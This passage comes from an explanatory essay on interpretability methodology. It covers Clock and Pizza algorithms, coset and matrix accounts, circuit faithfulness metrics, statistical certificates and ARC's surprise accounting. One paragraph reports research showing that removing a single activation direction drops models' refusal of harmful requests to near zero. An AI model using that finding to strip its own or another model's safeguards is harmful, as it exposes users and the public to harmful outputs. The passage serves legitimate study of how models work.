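$$\text{Clock: } \cos\bigl(w_k(a+b-c)\bigr)$$

$$\text{Pizza: } \left|\cos\bigl(w_k(a-b)/2\bigr)\right|\cos\bigl(w_k(a+b-c)\bigr)$$

The Pizza score has an extra factor, the distance of the average from the centre. For 3 + 5 this distance is 0.87, so 8 scores 1 under Clock and 0.87 under Pizza.

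For 0 + 6, the two numbers are at (1, 0) and (−1, 0), on opposite sides of the circle. Clock gives a cosine of −1 and a sine of 0, which is the position of 6. But the average of the two points is (0, 0), which has no direction, so Pizza gives every answer a score of zero. The pairs 1 + 7 and 2 + 8 have the same average, so Pizza gives them the same scores at this frequency, although their answers are 8 and 10.

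Networks can partly make up for this by adding the scores from several circles. Under the formula, this does not help with 0 + 6 modulo 12, because odd frequencies give only zeros and even ones give the answers 0 and 6 the same score. Zhong and colleagues used a modulus of 59, so no two numbers were exactly opposite. Their Pizza network relied mainly on circles with frequencies 17, 3 and 44. Two inputs that differ by 26 are almost opposite on the first circle, where the extra factor is only 0.03. On the other two it is 0.53 and 0.34, so the correct answer still gets the highest total.

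### Telling Clock from Pizza

Clock and Pizza can both solve the task, so final accuracy can't show which one a network uses. Their formulas differ in the score they give the correct answer, which is the same for every pair of inputs in Clock but depends on how far apart the inputs are in Pizza.

Zhong and colleagues turned this into a test they call distance irrelevance:

$$q = \frac{\text{average spread of correct-answer scores among pairs with the same difference}}{\text{spread of correct-answer scores among all pairs}}$$

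If the difference between the inputs determines the score, $q$ is 0. "The Clock and the Pizza" compared an ordinary transformer with one in which every position always receives the same amount of attention. The ordinary transformer had a $q$ of 0.85, which suggests the Clock algorithm, and the constant-attention one had a $q$ of 0.17, which suggests the Pizza algorithm.

They also removed all but one circle from each network. The constant-attention network's overall accuracy fell to 32.8%, and it got every answer wrong when the inputs differed by certain amounts, as the Pizza formula predicts. The ordinary transformer's accuracy did not depend on this difference. With three circles, the constant-attention network was 91.4% accurate and the ordinary one 100%.

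Another test measures how the scores respond to small changes in the inputs' positions. In Pizza, the scores depend only on the average of the two positions, so moving either input by the same small amount has the same effect. In Clock, the effect of moving one input depends on where the other is. The effects of moving each input were 99% similar in the constant-attention network and 33% similar in the ordinary one, where 100% means that the effects point in the same direction.

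A formula can fit a network's scores well without describing how the network computes them. With one circle left, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in the constant-attention network's scores. The Clock formula explained about 75%, even though the other tests all count against Clock. It fits this well because the two formulas have a correlation of about 0.90 across all inputs and answers. Someone who had considered only Clock might have accepted 75% as decent support for it.

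The evidence for Pizza is also incomplete. Zhong and colleagues ran every possible input through one layer to establish that it doubles the angle. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) points out that this treats the layer as a black box, so the test doesn't show how the layer does the doubling.

Networks can also learn methods other than Clock and Pizza. When Zhong and colleagues varied attention strength and network width, they saw sharp switches between the methods. Some networks placed the numbers on lines or more complicated curves, and many ran several imperfect copies of Pizza in parallel.

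### One algorithm or two

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) argues that Clock and Pizza are versions of a single algorithm based on the Chinese remainder theorem, which lets people find a number from its remainders. Suppose a number between 0 and 90 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and a remainder of 10 when divided by 13. The first condition allows 3, 10, 17 and so on, and the second allows 10, 23, 36 and so on. Only 10 is on both lists.

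A *coset* is a set of numbers that leave the same remainder when divided by a given number. A component whose activation rises and falls at a frequency that divides the modulus responds the same way to every member of a coset. At other frequencies, it responds similarly to numbers that are close together on the circle for that frequency. McCracken and colleagues call a set of such numbers an *approximate coset*. In their account, each frequency narrows down the possible answers, and several together identify the correct one.

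This account predicts how many frequencies a network needs. The theorem implies that, for a modulus of 59, four random frequencies give at least an even chance that every wrong answer scores below the right one by at least a tenth of the maximum. For a modulus of 1,000, six are enough. The number of frequencies found in trained networks did grow roughly with the logarithm of the modulus.

They tested networks with one to four layers, including both of Zhong and colleagues' designs. In many of these networks, they could replace the activations with fitted waves without losing accuracy. Deeper transformers needed more complicated waves that depended on the sum of the inputs as well as on each input. With a modulus of 66, networks of all designs tended to use frequencies that produce exact cosets, which is some evidence that the resemblance to the theorem is more than an analogy.

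*On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) similarly hypothesizes that the different network designs all approximate the same function through different intermediate steps. That function is addition, which maps each point on a torus (the surface of a doughnut, formed from two circles) to a point on one circle.

Whether this makes Clock and Pizza the same algorithm depends on how much detail we include in "algorithm". McCracken and colleagues compare them to two programs that search a graph in the same order but store their lists differently. The comparison seems fair, and the shared template predicts how many frequencies a network needs. But it doesn't predict that opposite inputs will cause problems in one network and not the other, so the distinction still matters for studying errors.

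### Shuffles, matrices and cosets

Researchers disagreed more sharply about networks that combine shuffles. Five cards can be shuffled into 120 orders, and doing two shuffles in a row has the same effect as some single shuffle. The network receives two shuffles, $a$ and $b$, and has to name the combined shuffle $ab$, which means doing $b$ first, then $a$. Mathematicians call a collection of operations a *group* if they can be combined in this way and each can be undone. Addition modulo 12 is also a group, since adding a number amounts to turning the clock hand.

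Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed that networks learn all such tasks in the same way. A *representation* $\rho$ assigns a matrix, or square grid of numbers, to each operation, so that multiplying two matrices gives the matrix of the combined operation. On their account, the network looks up $\rho(a)$ and $\rho(b)$, multiplies them, and gives each possible answer $c$ the score

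$$\operatorname{tr}\bigl(\rho(a)\rho(b)\rho(c^{-1})\bigr)$$

where $c^{-1}$ undoes $c$, and $\operatorname{tr}$, the trace, adds up the numbers on the diagonal. If $c$ is correct, the three operations cancel out and the trace is as large as possible. In the main representation they found for five cards, the trace equals the number of cards left in place minus one. The correct answer therefore scores 4, and a wrong answer scores at most 2. For modular addition, the matrices are rotations and the method reduces to Clock.

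They supported this with several kinds of evidence from a network trained on five cards. Two representations explained 84.8% of the variance in the network's scores and nearly all the variance in how it encoded its inputs. The researchers could also recover the matrix $\rho(ab)$ from the activations almost exactly. Removing the part of the activations corresponding to the main representation raised the loss from about 0.000002 to 7.55, which is worse than guessing. They found the same signs in networks trained on seven groups, although networks that differed only in their random starting values often used different representations.

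In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) repeated the setup for five and six cards and concluded that the networks do not multiply matrices. They proposed that individual neurons instead check simple facts about where cards go.

Suppose a neuron checks whether the combined shuffle moves the card in position 1 to position 5. This happens when shuffle $b$ moves the card to the one position from which shuffle $a$ moves a card to position 5. The neuron can check this by adding two numbers. The first is 4, 2, 0, −2 or −4, depending on the position where $b$ puts the card. The second is the negative of the number for the position from which $a$ moves a card to position 5. The sum is zero exactly when the two positions are the same.

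All the shuffles that move position 1 to position 5 form a coset, much like the numbers that share a remainder. There are 25 such cosets, one for each pair of starting and finishing positions, and knowing which of them a shuffle belongs to is enough to identify it.

Much of the evidence for matrix multiplication fits this account equally well. The number of positions on which $ab$ and $c$ agree is the number of cards that $abc^{-1}$ leaves in place, which is the trace plus one, so a network that counts agreements will produce scores that closely follow the trace. The 25 facts also form a 5×5 matrix for $ab$, and weighted sums of its entries give the smaller matrix that Chughtai and colleagues recovered. Recovering the smaller matrix shows that the network has this information, but not that it multiplied two matrices to get it.

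The evidence favouring cosets came from examining and altering individual neurons. In 128 networks trained on five cards and 100 trained on six, over 99.2% of neurons had inputs that varied less within the cosets of some subgroup than overall, and most of these inputs were almost constant on each coset. The researchers picked the best match from 156 subgroups for five cards and 1,455 for six, but matches this close are very unlikely to occur by chance. When they removed the neurons without this pattern, 126 of the 128 five-card networks kept exactly the same accuracy.

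The most persuasive result came from a change that improved the network's performance. These neurons output zero whenever their sum is negative, so a zero may mean either a match or a negative sum. If zero signals a match, replacing each output with the absolute value of the sum should remove this ambiguity. When Stander and colleagues made this change, the average loss fell from about $2\times10^{-6}$ to $4\times10^{-13}$. They argue that matrix multiplication gives no reason to expect this improvement. In another test, reversing the sign of the inputs from both shuffles left accuracy at 100%, while reversing only one reduced it to zero, as expected if the two numbers have to cancel out.

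This makes cosets the better account of the networks trained on shuffles. The evidence is weaker for other groups and for transformers, which Chughtai and colleagues studied and Stander and colleagues did not. Stander and colleagues also reported finding neither the tables of matrices nor the matrix multiplication, except in a simple case with single numbers, but that is weaker evidence than the successful prediction about absolute values.

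In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024), Wu and colleagues tried to reconcile the coset and matrix accounts. Some functions are constant on cosets and also combine the entries of a single representation, so a neuron can fit both descriptions. Finding a representation in a neuron's activity therefore does not rule out a coset mechanism. McCracken and colleagues go further and conjecture that exact or approximate cosets will appear in networks trained on any group, but they acknowledge that they did not explore the groups between the simplest and the most general. *Multiplication Beyond Groups* (2026) extends the matrix account to operations that do not form a group.

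### Counting explanations

Both disputes involved only a few explanations that people had thought of. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, searched for every explanation in networks small enough to make this feasible. They wanted to know whether common interpretability tests guarantee *identifiability*, meaning that only one explanation passes.

The main example is a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each that computes XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. XOR can be built from simpler logical steps in several ways. One way is to check that at least one input is 1 and that the inputs are not both 1. Another is to check whether only the left input is 1 or only the right input is 1.

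The researchers searched in two directions. In the search that started from the network, they ran every possible circuit on its own and called it perfect if it still gave every correct answer. For each perfect circuit, they listed the ways of labelling its neurons with logical operations that were consistent with the activations. These labels can be ambiguous. For example, if a neuron outputs 0, 1 or 2 depending on how many of its two inputs are 1, it is an OR when any value above 0.5 counts as "true" and an AND when only values above 1.5 do.

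They found 85 perfect circuits, with an average of 535.8 interpretations each, or 45,543 in all.

They also worked in the opposite direction, starting with two algorithms for XOR and searching for groups of neurons that could carry out the intermediate steps. They required perfect interchange intervention accuracy, meaning that swapping activations between inputs always had the effect on the output that the algorithm predicted. Both algorithms passed, with a total of 159 different ways to assign their steps to groups of neurons. They tested only two algorithms in this example, although their method of listing formulas produces 56 for XOR.

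Larger networks had more explanations. As the researchers widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of placements rose from 8 to 3,700. These counts exclude networks for which they found no explanation, and the interpretation counts are lower bounds because they skipped the largest circuits. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one placement, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation.

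Training a network on several logical operations at once reduced the numbers of circuits and interpretations, but only up to about four operations. Adding noise to the training inputs reduced the number of circuits but increased the number of interpretations. The researchers also trained a larger network to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones. Its small final layers alone had 3,209 valid circuits, and each of these could be combined with any valid circuit in the earlier layers.

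These results show that passing one of these tests, even perfectly, is weak evidence that an explanation is the right one. They do not show that the XOR network has 45,702 mechanisms. Méloux and colleagues count explanations as incompatible even if they place the same algorithm in different neurons. More than one circuit may also be real, since a network can contain several working routes to the answer. And their circuit test checks only whether a circuit is sufficient for the behaviour, not whether it is necessary.

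### Mappings that fit almost any network

An interchange intervention requires a mapping between an algorithm's variables and the network's activations. Simple mappings pair each variable with particular neurons, while others use *linear* combinations (weighted sums) of neurons. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) asked in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* what happens if the mapping can be arbitrarily complex.

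They proved that a perfect mapping then exists between any algorithm for a task and any network that solves that task, under fairly weak conditions. The inputs must be countable, as texts and digital images are. Different inputs must produce different activations at every layer, and every layer must be able to produce every output. The network also needs enough neurons to match the steps of the algorithm.

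The look-up program helps explain why this works. If it added two copies of its input, replacing one copy of 7 with a 9 should make it print 16. The program has no second copy, but a complex enough mapping could do the addition itself and translate "the copies are 9 and 7" into "go to row 8", which does print 16. The program's hundred rows aren't enough for every combination, but a network's activations can take vastly more values.

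Sutter and colleagues showed that researchers can also find such mappings in practice. They used language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters and sentences like the one about Anna and Tom. The algorithm determines which of two patterns the names follow, then picks the remaining name. With flexible mappings, its interchange accuracy was essentially perfect in untrained models and high in the two smallest trained models, which never learned the task. In a smaller network that compares pairs of inputs, interchange accuracy with flexible mappings was over 80% before training.

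An untrained network has not learned any algorithm for choosing names. A high score from a flexible mapping is therefore weak evidence about how the network works, and the same score from a trained network would be no more informative.

### Replies to the problem

One reply is to allow only linear mappings. In Sutter and colleagues' largest model, these scored well only as the model learned the task, which is desirable. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) adds that nobody had yet found a pretrained large language model in which a variable that affects the output required a non-linear mapping. But it also describes small networks that store sequences non-linearly, which a linear mapping would miss. In Sutter and colleagues' experiments, even linear mappings sometimes did better than the model itself, so they too may contribute part of the solution.

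A compromise is to allow complicated mappings but penalize them, much as description length penalizes extra variables in a regression. Sutter and colleagues note that researchers had the same debate about complicated probes and never settled on a principled penalty. An untrained network can at least provide a baseline. If a mapping works equally well before and after training, its success is not evidence that the network learned the algorithm.

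Testing the mapping on inputs that differ in kind from those used to fit it is more demanding. Sutter and colleagues found that the flexible mapping passed on unseen sentences but failed when the names used for testing differed from those used for fitting. Researchers should therefore hold out something that the algorithm treats as irrelevant, such as the particular names. This makes it much harder for the mapping to succeed by memorising cases, though it would not reject every wrong explanation.

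Researchers can also add criteria for choosing between explanations. Méloux and colleagues doubt that preferring the smallest circuit would help much, since one extra neuron is a poor reason to reject a completely different explanation. They suggest requiring an explanation to account for the parts it leaves out. They also suggest combining several kinds of evidence, as Vilas and colleagues recommend. For example, a test of necessity could rule out some of the 85 perfect circuits.

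Finally, one can accept several explanations at once. Méloux and colleagues point to the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics, which describe the world differently but make identical predictions. This comparison fits explanations that no experiment could separate. Disabling a neuron could separate many of the XOR explanations, however, because circuits in different neurons imply different effects.

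The proposed test with matched mazes faces the same risk. A flexible enough probe could probably find the straight-line distance to the cheese even in an untrained maze network, because the network's activations still contain most of the picture. Researchers should therefore choose a linear probe in advance and repeat the procedure on an untrained copy of the network.

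## How much evidence a circuit claim needs

Researchers often judge a circuit by replacing the activations outside it and measuring how much of the network's behaviour remains. A high score is weaker evidence for the circuit than it may seem, because the score also depends on exactly what they replace, what they put in its place and how they average the results. Some methods also find plausible explanations even in untrained networks.

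### Scores that change with the test

One of the most studied circuits is the one in GPT-2 that completes "Anna and Tom went out, and Tom gave a key to" with "Anna". GPT-2 gives every possible next word a raw score, so researchers can measure how far the right name leads the wrong one. Kevin Wang and colleagues, who described the circuit, divided the circuit's lead by the full network's:

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{\text{circuit's average lead}}{\text{full network's average lead}}$$

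They got 87%.

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, repeated the measurement in other reasonable ways. Wang and colleagues had replaced the output of each attention head outside the circuit with its average over similar sentences. When Miller and his co-authors instead replaced individual connections, which suits a circuit defined by its connections, the median score was well over 100%, meaning that the circuit typically favoured the right name more strongly than GPT-2 itself does. Scores fell when they took the replacements from a single sentence rather than an average, or replaced activations at every word position. They also compared seven earlier papers and found that no two used the same method.

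A circuit's score also depends on whether the leads are averaged before or after dividing. Suppose the full network's lead is 4 on one sentence and 0.5 on another, and the circuit's lead is 3 and 1. Dividing the average leads gives 2 / 2.25, or 89%. Calculating a percentage for each sentence gives 75% and 200%, which average 138%. Miller and colleagues also got much higher scores on real sentences when they averaged the percentages. A few sentences scored tens of thousands of per cent, which can happen when the full network's lead is close to zero. A circuit can therefore match GPT-2 well on average but badly on many individual sentences.

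Some of these differences arise because the tests require different things of a circuit. Setting an activation to zero removes all the information in it, including information that every sentence shares, such as the fact that the next word should be a name. Replacing the activation with its average over similar sentences keeps the shared information. The circuit therefore has to compute that a name comes next to pass the first test, but only has to select the right name to pass the second.

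Miller and colleagues showed this with tiny transformers compiled from known programs, so the correct circuit should have been beyond dispute. In one, a connection carries only the positions of the symbols, which are the same for every input. Setting it to zero breaks the program, but replacing it with its value from another input changes nothing. Earlier researchers had counted such connections as part of the correct circuit, so three automatic methods for finding circuits seemed to make mistakes. The methods were looking for circuits that still work when the rest of the model takes its values from another input. When Miller and colleagues defined the correct circuit using the same kind of replacement, and applied all the methods to connections, all three found it perfectly.

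### Tests against random circuits

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, turned three common expectations of a circuit into statistical tests. A circuit should do the task as well as the full network, the rest of the network should contain nothing relevant to the task, and the circuit should have no unnecessary connections.

| Circuit | As good as the network | Nothing left without it | No unnecessary connections |
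|---|---|---|---|
| Two compiled programs | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Completing a repeated pattern | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Naming variables in Python documentation | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Picking the right name (GPT-2) | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Picking a later year (GPT-2) | Fail | Fail | Fail |

Passing either of the first two tests is weaker evidence than it looks. A circuit passes if the data show no clear failure, and Shi and colleagues did not study how often the tests miss failures.

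The failures in the last column were substantial. The researchers could remove about 20% of the connections in the circuit for names and about 50% of those in the circuit for years with little effect on faithfulness.

They also used an easier test, which compares a circuit with 100 random ones. The circuit has to beat 96 of them to show with 95% confidence that it is more faithful than at least 90% of random circuits. Both GPT-2 circuits did this even when the random circuits contained 90% of the network. So the researchers who found these circuits had located something important, but had not identified exactly which parts of the network belong to it.

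Oddly, replacing the activations in either GPT-2 circuit with those from an altered sentence did more damage than replacing the activations in the whole network. Shi and colleagues concluded that damage alone is not enough to judge a circuit.

The field still lacks a common standard. In their 2026 survey, Barez and colleagues proposed one that evaluates mechanistic claims along five dimensions.

### Findings in untrained networks

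In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. In a standard analysis, activity in some parts of the salmon's brain appeared to predict the emotions in the photographs. The researchers had tested many places without correcting for the number of tests, so some were bound to look significant by chance.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) reports a similar result from a language model with random parameters, which had learned nothing. The researchers gave it 300 sentences from film reviews, looked for activations that correlated with whether the review was positive, and found some. This is expected, because if someone tests 200 unrelated activations at the 5% level, about ten will seem significant by chance.

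Correcting for the number of tests removes these false findings. Probes are harder to deal with, because a probe trained on the same random network predicted whether reviews were positive better than chance. Even with random parameters, the network produces different activations for different words, so the probe may have succeeded by learning for itself that "terrible" usually means a bad review, rather than by luck.

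As with flexible mappings, the remedy is to compare the result with those from randomised copies of the network. With 20 copies, the trained network would score higher than all of them by chance at most once in 21 times (4.8%). Researchers can also randomise just one block of layers to find where a result arises, or use a partly trained version to find when. Many of these checks take little compute, even for large models.

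However, beating a random network shows only that training made a difference, not that the proposed explanation is better than others that fit equally well. This is the problem of identifiability.

### Checking results as they come in

Researchers often check their results every few hundred interventions and stop when the score seems good enough. An ordinary margin of error doesn't account for this, because it assumes that they chose the number of interventions in advance. Each check gives them another chance to stop when the score is good by luck.

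Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, proposes ranges that hold at every moment at once with a stated probability, such as 95%. One way to calculate them is to imagine a gambler who bets against a particular value $m$ for the true average score. The gambler starts with one unit of money, and after $n$ interventions with scores $Y_1, \dots, Y_n$ has

$$K_n(m) = \prod_{t=1}^{n}\bigl(1+\lambda_t(Y_t-m)\bigr)$$

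where $\lambda_t$ is the size and direction of each bet, chosen before seeing the score. If $m$ is the true average, the bets are fair, and the chance that the gambler's money ever reaches 20 units is at most 5%. Researchers can therefore reject any $m$ for which it does, however often they look.

Asiaee applied this to circuits of 3 to 13 heads for the task with two names. The 13-head circuit recovered about 97% of the behaviour. Showing that the true figure was at least 90% took 102 interventions, compared with 1,875 using a simpler method that ignores how little the scores vary. The 3-head circuit needed 110 interventions.

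These figures are consistent with the earlier problems with the same task. Asiaee restored a circuit's activations in an altered sentence instead of replacing everything outside the circuit, so the 97% and 87% figures cannot be compared. Asiaee also counted any recovery above 100% as 100%, which hides the kind of overshoot Miller and colleagues found.

A precise score can still depend heavily on the test. Asiaee compared a network that recognises handwritten digits with a pruned version by swapping activations between images in both networks. The two networks agreed 99% of the time when each activation had a 10% chance of being swapped, but only 69% of the time when the chance was 50%. Both figures are correct, but they measure agreement under different amounts of swapping. Asiaee acknowledges that certifying a score doesn't show that it captures the mechanism.

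### Equal errors in unequal models

Researchers who replace part of a language model with a simplified version often report how much the model's loss rises. The same rise can be more serious in a larger model, because better models have less avoidable loss left and each further reduction takes more computation than the last.

Suppose a model's avoidable loss is proportional to $C^{-0.15}$, where $C$ is the computation used to train it. A simplification adds 0.1 to the avoidable loss of two models, raising the small model's from 1.3 to 1.4 and the large model's from 0.3 to 0.4. The simplified small model predicts as well as one trained with 61% of the original computation, but the simplified large model predicts only as well as one trained with 15%.

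The same output error may mean that a larger model has lost more structure than a smaller one. A few simple circuits might be enough to predict most common words, so a large model could lose many of its other circuits before its average loss changed much. This is plausible but hasn't been measured, because nobody knows how to convert lost computation into lost circuits.

Percentages can make the damage from simplifying a model look smaller than it is. If a model's loss is 2, a simplification raises it to 3 and disabling a whole layer raises it to 13, the simplification "recovers" 91% of the loss. Yet a rise from 2 to 3 could undo most of the benefit of the model's training. Papers should at least report the three losses as well as the percentage.

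### The distance to the nearest falsifying mechanism

The statistical methods so far put a margin of error on a particular circuit's score. In the preprint *Same behavior, different mechanism*, Diaoxuan He, Linqian Wu and two co-authors calculate how many interventions it takes to establish a claim about a mechanism, and when no number would be enough.

They start with a claim that is either true or false, such as "swapping these three heads changes the answer more than 90% of the time". Next, they specify which interventions and recordings the experiment allows. They then consider every mechanism that would make the claim false and look for the one whose results would be hardest to distinguish from the real network's. The distance to that mechanism is

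$$D^* = \max_{w}\,\min_{\theta'}\,\sum_a w_a\,\text{KL}\bigl(P_\theta^a \,\|\, P_{\theta'}^a\bigr)$$

Here $\theta$ is the real mechanism, $\theta'$ is any mechanism that makes the claim false, and $w_a$ is the share of trials spent on intervention $a$. $P_\theta^a$ gives the probability of each result of that intervention. The KL term is the average evidence per trial for $\theta$ over $\theta'$, measured in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). The minimum is reached at the closest falsifying mechanism, and the maximum at the best division of trials among the interventions.

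A *certificate* is a rule that asserts a claim with a stated maximum probability of error, $\alpha$, whatever the true mechanism is. Any certificate that is sure to assert a true claim eventually needs an average of at least

$$n_{\min} = \frac{\ln(1/\alpha)}{D^*}$$

trials. For an error of 5%, $\ln(1/0.05)$ is about 3. If each trial provides 0.01 nats, the minimum is therefore 3 / 0.01, or about 300 trials.

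If the distance is zero, no number of trials is enough. For example, no one can tell the adding program from the look-up program by entering numbers from 0 to 99. The preprint gives a similar example of two small networks that, at a certain delay, produce the same outputs from the same inputs. But recording a single internal unit gives odds of 20 to 1 in favour of the right network after about 17 trials.

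For a claim about one circuit, the distance is easy to calculate. Suppose swapping the circuit's activations succeeds with probability $\mu$, and the claim is that this probability is above a threshold $\tau$. The closest falsifying mechanism is one that succeeds with probability exactly $\tau$, so

$$D^* = \mu\ln\frac{\mu}{\tau}+(1-\mu)\ln\frac{1-\mu}{1-\tau}$$

With a threshold of 90% and an error of 5%, this gives:

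| True success rate | Evidence per trial | Minimum average number of trials |
|---|---|---|
| 94% | 0.0102 nats | about 290 |
| 92% | 0.0024 nats | about 1,260 |
| 91% | 0.0006 nats | about 5,230 |

Each time the gap to the threshold halves, the number of trials needed rises about fourfold, just as halving a margin of error takes four times as much data. In practice, certificates for circuits in small recurrent networks and GPT-2 models needed between 3.5 and 19 times the minimum number of trials, so a claim with a minimum of 300 might take about 1,000 to 5,700.

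### Circuit size in equally accurate networks

The researchers used this theory to study *circuit size*, which they define as the number of components in the smallest set that carries the answer when its activations are swapped. They trained 30 small recurrent networks, each with six hidden units, to read a sequence one digit at a time and report whether the number of ones was odd or even. They tested every set of hidden units with interchange interventions between pairs of sequences.

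All 30 networks were 100% accurate. At a 90% threshold, the circuit had two units in ten networks, three in nineteen and four in one, so accuracy did not determine circuit size.

Six GPT-2 models were all at least 98.9% accurate on the task with two names, but they did not all need the same number of attention heads. OpenAI's original needed three, while five versions that others had trained from different random starting points needed two each.

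Circuit size can change abruptly even when a network hardly changes. Suppose the threshold is 90%. If the best pair of heads succeeds 89.9% of the time and the best trio 95%, the circuit size is three. If training raises the best pair to 90.1%, the size drops to two. With a threshold of 95%, one GPT-2 model went from two heads to three and back during the second half of its training. A difference of one head may therefore mean very little, and establishing it near the threshold takes a great many trials.

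### Showing that a small circuit suffices

The researchers then tested such claims on seven language models with 0.4 to 7.6 billion parameters. The tasks were choosing the right name, recalling a country's capital and answering multiple-choice questions. For each task, they searched for small sets of heads and estimated each set's success rate in a pilot. Before the main test, they recorded each claim, the sets of heads that might support it and a predicted range for the number of interventions.

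Certification succeeded for 220 of 223 claims and took between 32 and about 45,000 interventions for each. The number of interventions fell within the predicted range for 89% of them. These were meant to be 80% ranges, so they were slightly too wide. Every certified set also passed its threshold on a separate sample.

All of these claims had the form "some set of at most $k$ heads suffices", so one working set is enough to prove them. The certificate scores the evidence for each candidate set, much as the gambler's money did, and averages the scores. If the claim is false, the average reaches 20 at most 5% of the time. With 470 equally weighted candidates, a single working set would need a score of 470 × 20, or 9,400, to bring the average to 20 by itself. Because evidence multiplies from trial to trial, this takes about 9.1 nats instead of 3, or roughly three times as many trials.

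The researchers reduced the required evidence further by giving more weight to the most promising candidates. The first candidate had a weight of one half, so its evidence had to reach only 40.

### Showing that no smaller circuit suffices

To show that three heads are the minimum, researchers have to rule out every individual head and every pair of heads. A model with 336 heads has 56,280 pairs. Testing each head in a model individually took about 1,000 interventions, and testing all the pairs took between 100,000 and 300,000.

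Most pairs can be ruled out with few tests because they do almost nothing. If a pair really worked at least 90% of the time, it would fail twice in a row at most 1% of the time, so two failures are usually enough to dismiss it. But the number of sets grows quickly with their size. The same model has more than six million sets of three heads, so showing that a circuit needs at least four heads takes far more computation.

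The researchers certified all 118 claims of this kind that they tested. In 6 of the 16 combinations of model and task, they established the exact circuit size. For example, three models from one family recall capitals with at least 99.9% accuracy. The model with 1.5 billion parameters needs exactly two heads, and the models with 0.5 and 3 billion each need exactly three.

Choosing the best-looking set is much less reliable than using the certificate. In simulations, this method tested every candidate set in a GPT-2 model on the same prompts and accepted a claim if any set scored above the threshold. It accepted claims that were false by half a percentage point 38% of the time with 100 prompts and 16% of the time with 2,000. The certificate accepted none of these false claims in 3,600 simulated audits.

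### Limits of the preprint

The preprint has not been peer reviewed, and the researchers ran each audit of the seven language models only once. They tested only claims that the pilot suggested were true and that they predicted would need few enough interventions to fit their budget, so the figure of 220 out of 223 doesn't mean that circuit claims are nearly always true. The certificates used about 340,000 interventions in total, but finding and piloting the candidates had already taken about eight million.

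A bigger limitation is the definition of a circuit. For the language models, the researchers swapped the outputs of heads only at the last position in the text, where the model is about to answer. A set of heads can pass this test just by relaying an answer that other parts of the model computed. By this standard, the output cell alone would be the whole circuit in either doubling program. This helps explain why three heads suffice in GPT-2, whereas the circuit Wang and colleagues described includes more than two dozen.

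The researchers applied the same method to refusals of harmful requests. In five models, they certified that removing a single direction from the activations makes the model refuse at most 10% of the time. Refusal rates fell from between 65% and 91% to at most 1.4%. But a response counted as a refusal only if its first 12 tokens (words or parts of words) contained a refusal phrase, so a model producing nonsense would have counted as no longer refusing. The result also doesn't rule out that other directions matter.

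The certificates are still an improvement for the claims they cover, because they protect researchers against mistaking luck for a result. But researchers also have to show that a certified claim is useful for understanding the mechanism.

### Compact proofs

A mathematical proof can cover every possible input, unlike a sample. Jason Gross, Rajashree Agrawal, Lawrence Chan and others connected proofs with circuits in a study supported by the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that works on AI safety. They trained a small transformer to find the largest of several numbers, then proved several lower bounds on its accuracy.

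As ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* explains, the longest proof about a network's accuracy checks every input and gives the exact figure. The shortest proves only that the accuracy is at least 0%, which is true of any network. Between these extremes, understanding the network can give a better bound for a proof of the same length. A *compact proof* is short but still gives a good bound, and finding one is evidence that somebody has understood why the network works.

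In the doubling example, we can prove that the adding program is always right just by noting that $x + x = 2x$. To prove the same of the look-up program, we would have to check all hundred rows. The two programs have the same outputs but need proofs of very different lengths, so we can learn something about a program's procedure from the length of its proof.

ARC doubts that such proofs will ever work for large networks, because a proof has to allow for the worst possible interaction between parts that have little to do with the task. Suppose the right answer leads by 2 points, and 1,000 irrelevant parts could each change the lead by up to 0.01. In the worst case they all reduce the lead, by a total of 10, so the proof fails. If the changes are in random directions, they typically add up to about 0.3, which is too small to change the answer.

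ARC would therefore accept *heuristic explanations*, which are arguments that assume parts are unrelated until someone finds a reason to think otherwise. For the transformer that finds the largest number, a heuristic explanation gave estimates much closer to the true accuracy than the proofs' lower bounds. But heuristic explanations can be wrong. If training had caused the irrelevant parts to reinforce each other on one rare input, a safety researcher who relied on the assumption would miss the kind of failure they want to find.

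### Surprise accounting

Heuristic explanations need a score that rewards accuracy without letting people add detail for nothing. ARC proposes *surprise accounting*:

$$\text{total surprise} = \text{surprise of the explanation} + \text{surprise given the explanation}$$

One way to score an explanation is to add two quantities, both in bits, where a lower total is better. The first counts the choices that the explanation depends on, and the second measures how unlikely the behaviour would still be if we knew only the explanation. The total is similar to description length, but applied to an explanation of a network's internal structure.

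ARC's example is a network of logic gates with eight true-or-false inputs that outputs "true" for all 256 possible input combinations. With no explanation, each output could have been true or false, so the total surprise is 256 bits.

The last gate is an OR, which outputs "true" if at least one of its two inputs is true. This happens three quarters of the time for random inputs. Specifying that the gate is an OR rather than an AND takes 1 bit, and leaves $256\log_2(4/3)$, or about 106 bits.

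The bottom half of the network always gives the opposite answer to the top half. One of them is always true, so the OR gate always outputs "true".

| Explanation | Surprise of the explanation | Surprise given the explanation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 bits | 256 bits | 256 bits |
| The last gate is an OR | 1 bit | 106.25 bits | 107.25 bits |
| Also, the NOT gates follow a pattern | 16 bits | 91.17 bits | 107.17 bits |
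| Also, the AND and OR gates follow a pattern | 23 bits | 0 bits | 23 bits |

The pattern of NOT gates hardly improves the total score by itself, but it is half of the best explanation. Someone who stopped when the score levelled off would miss this.

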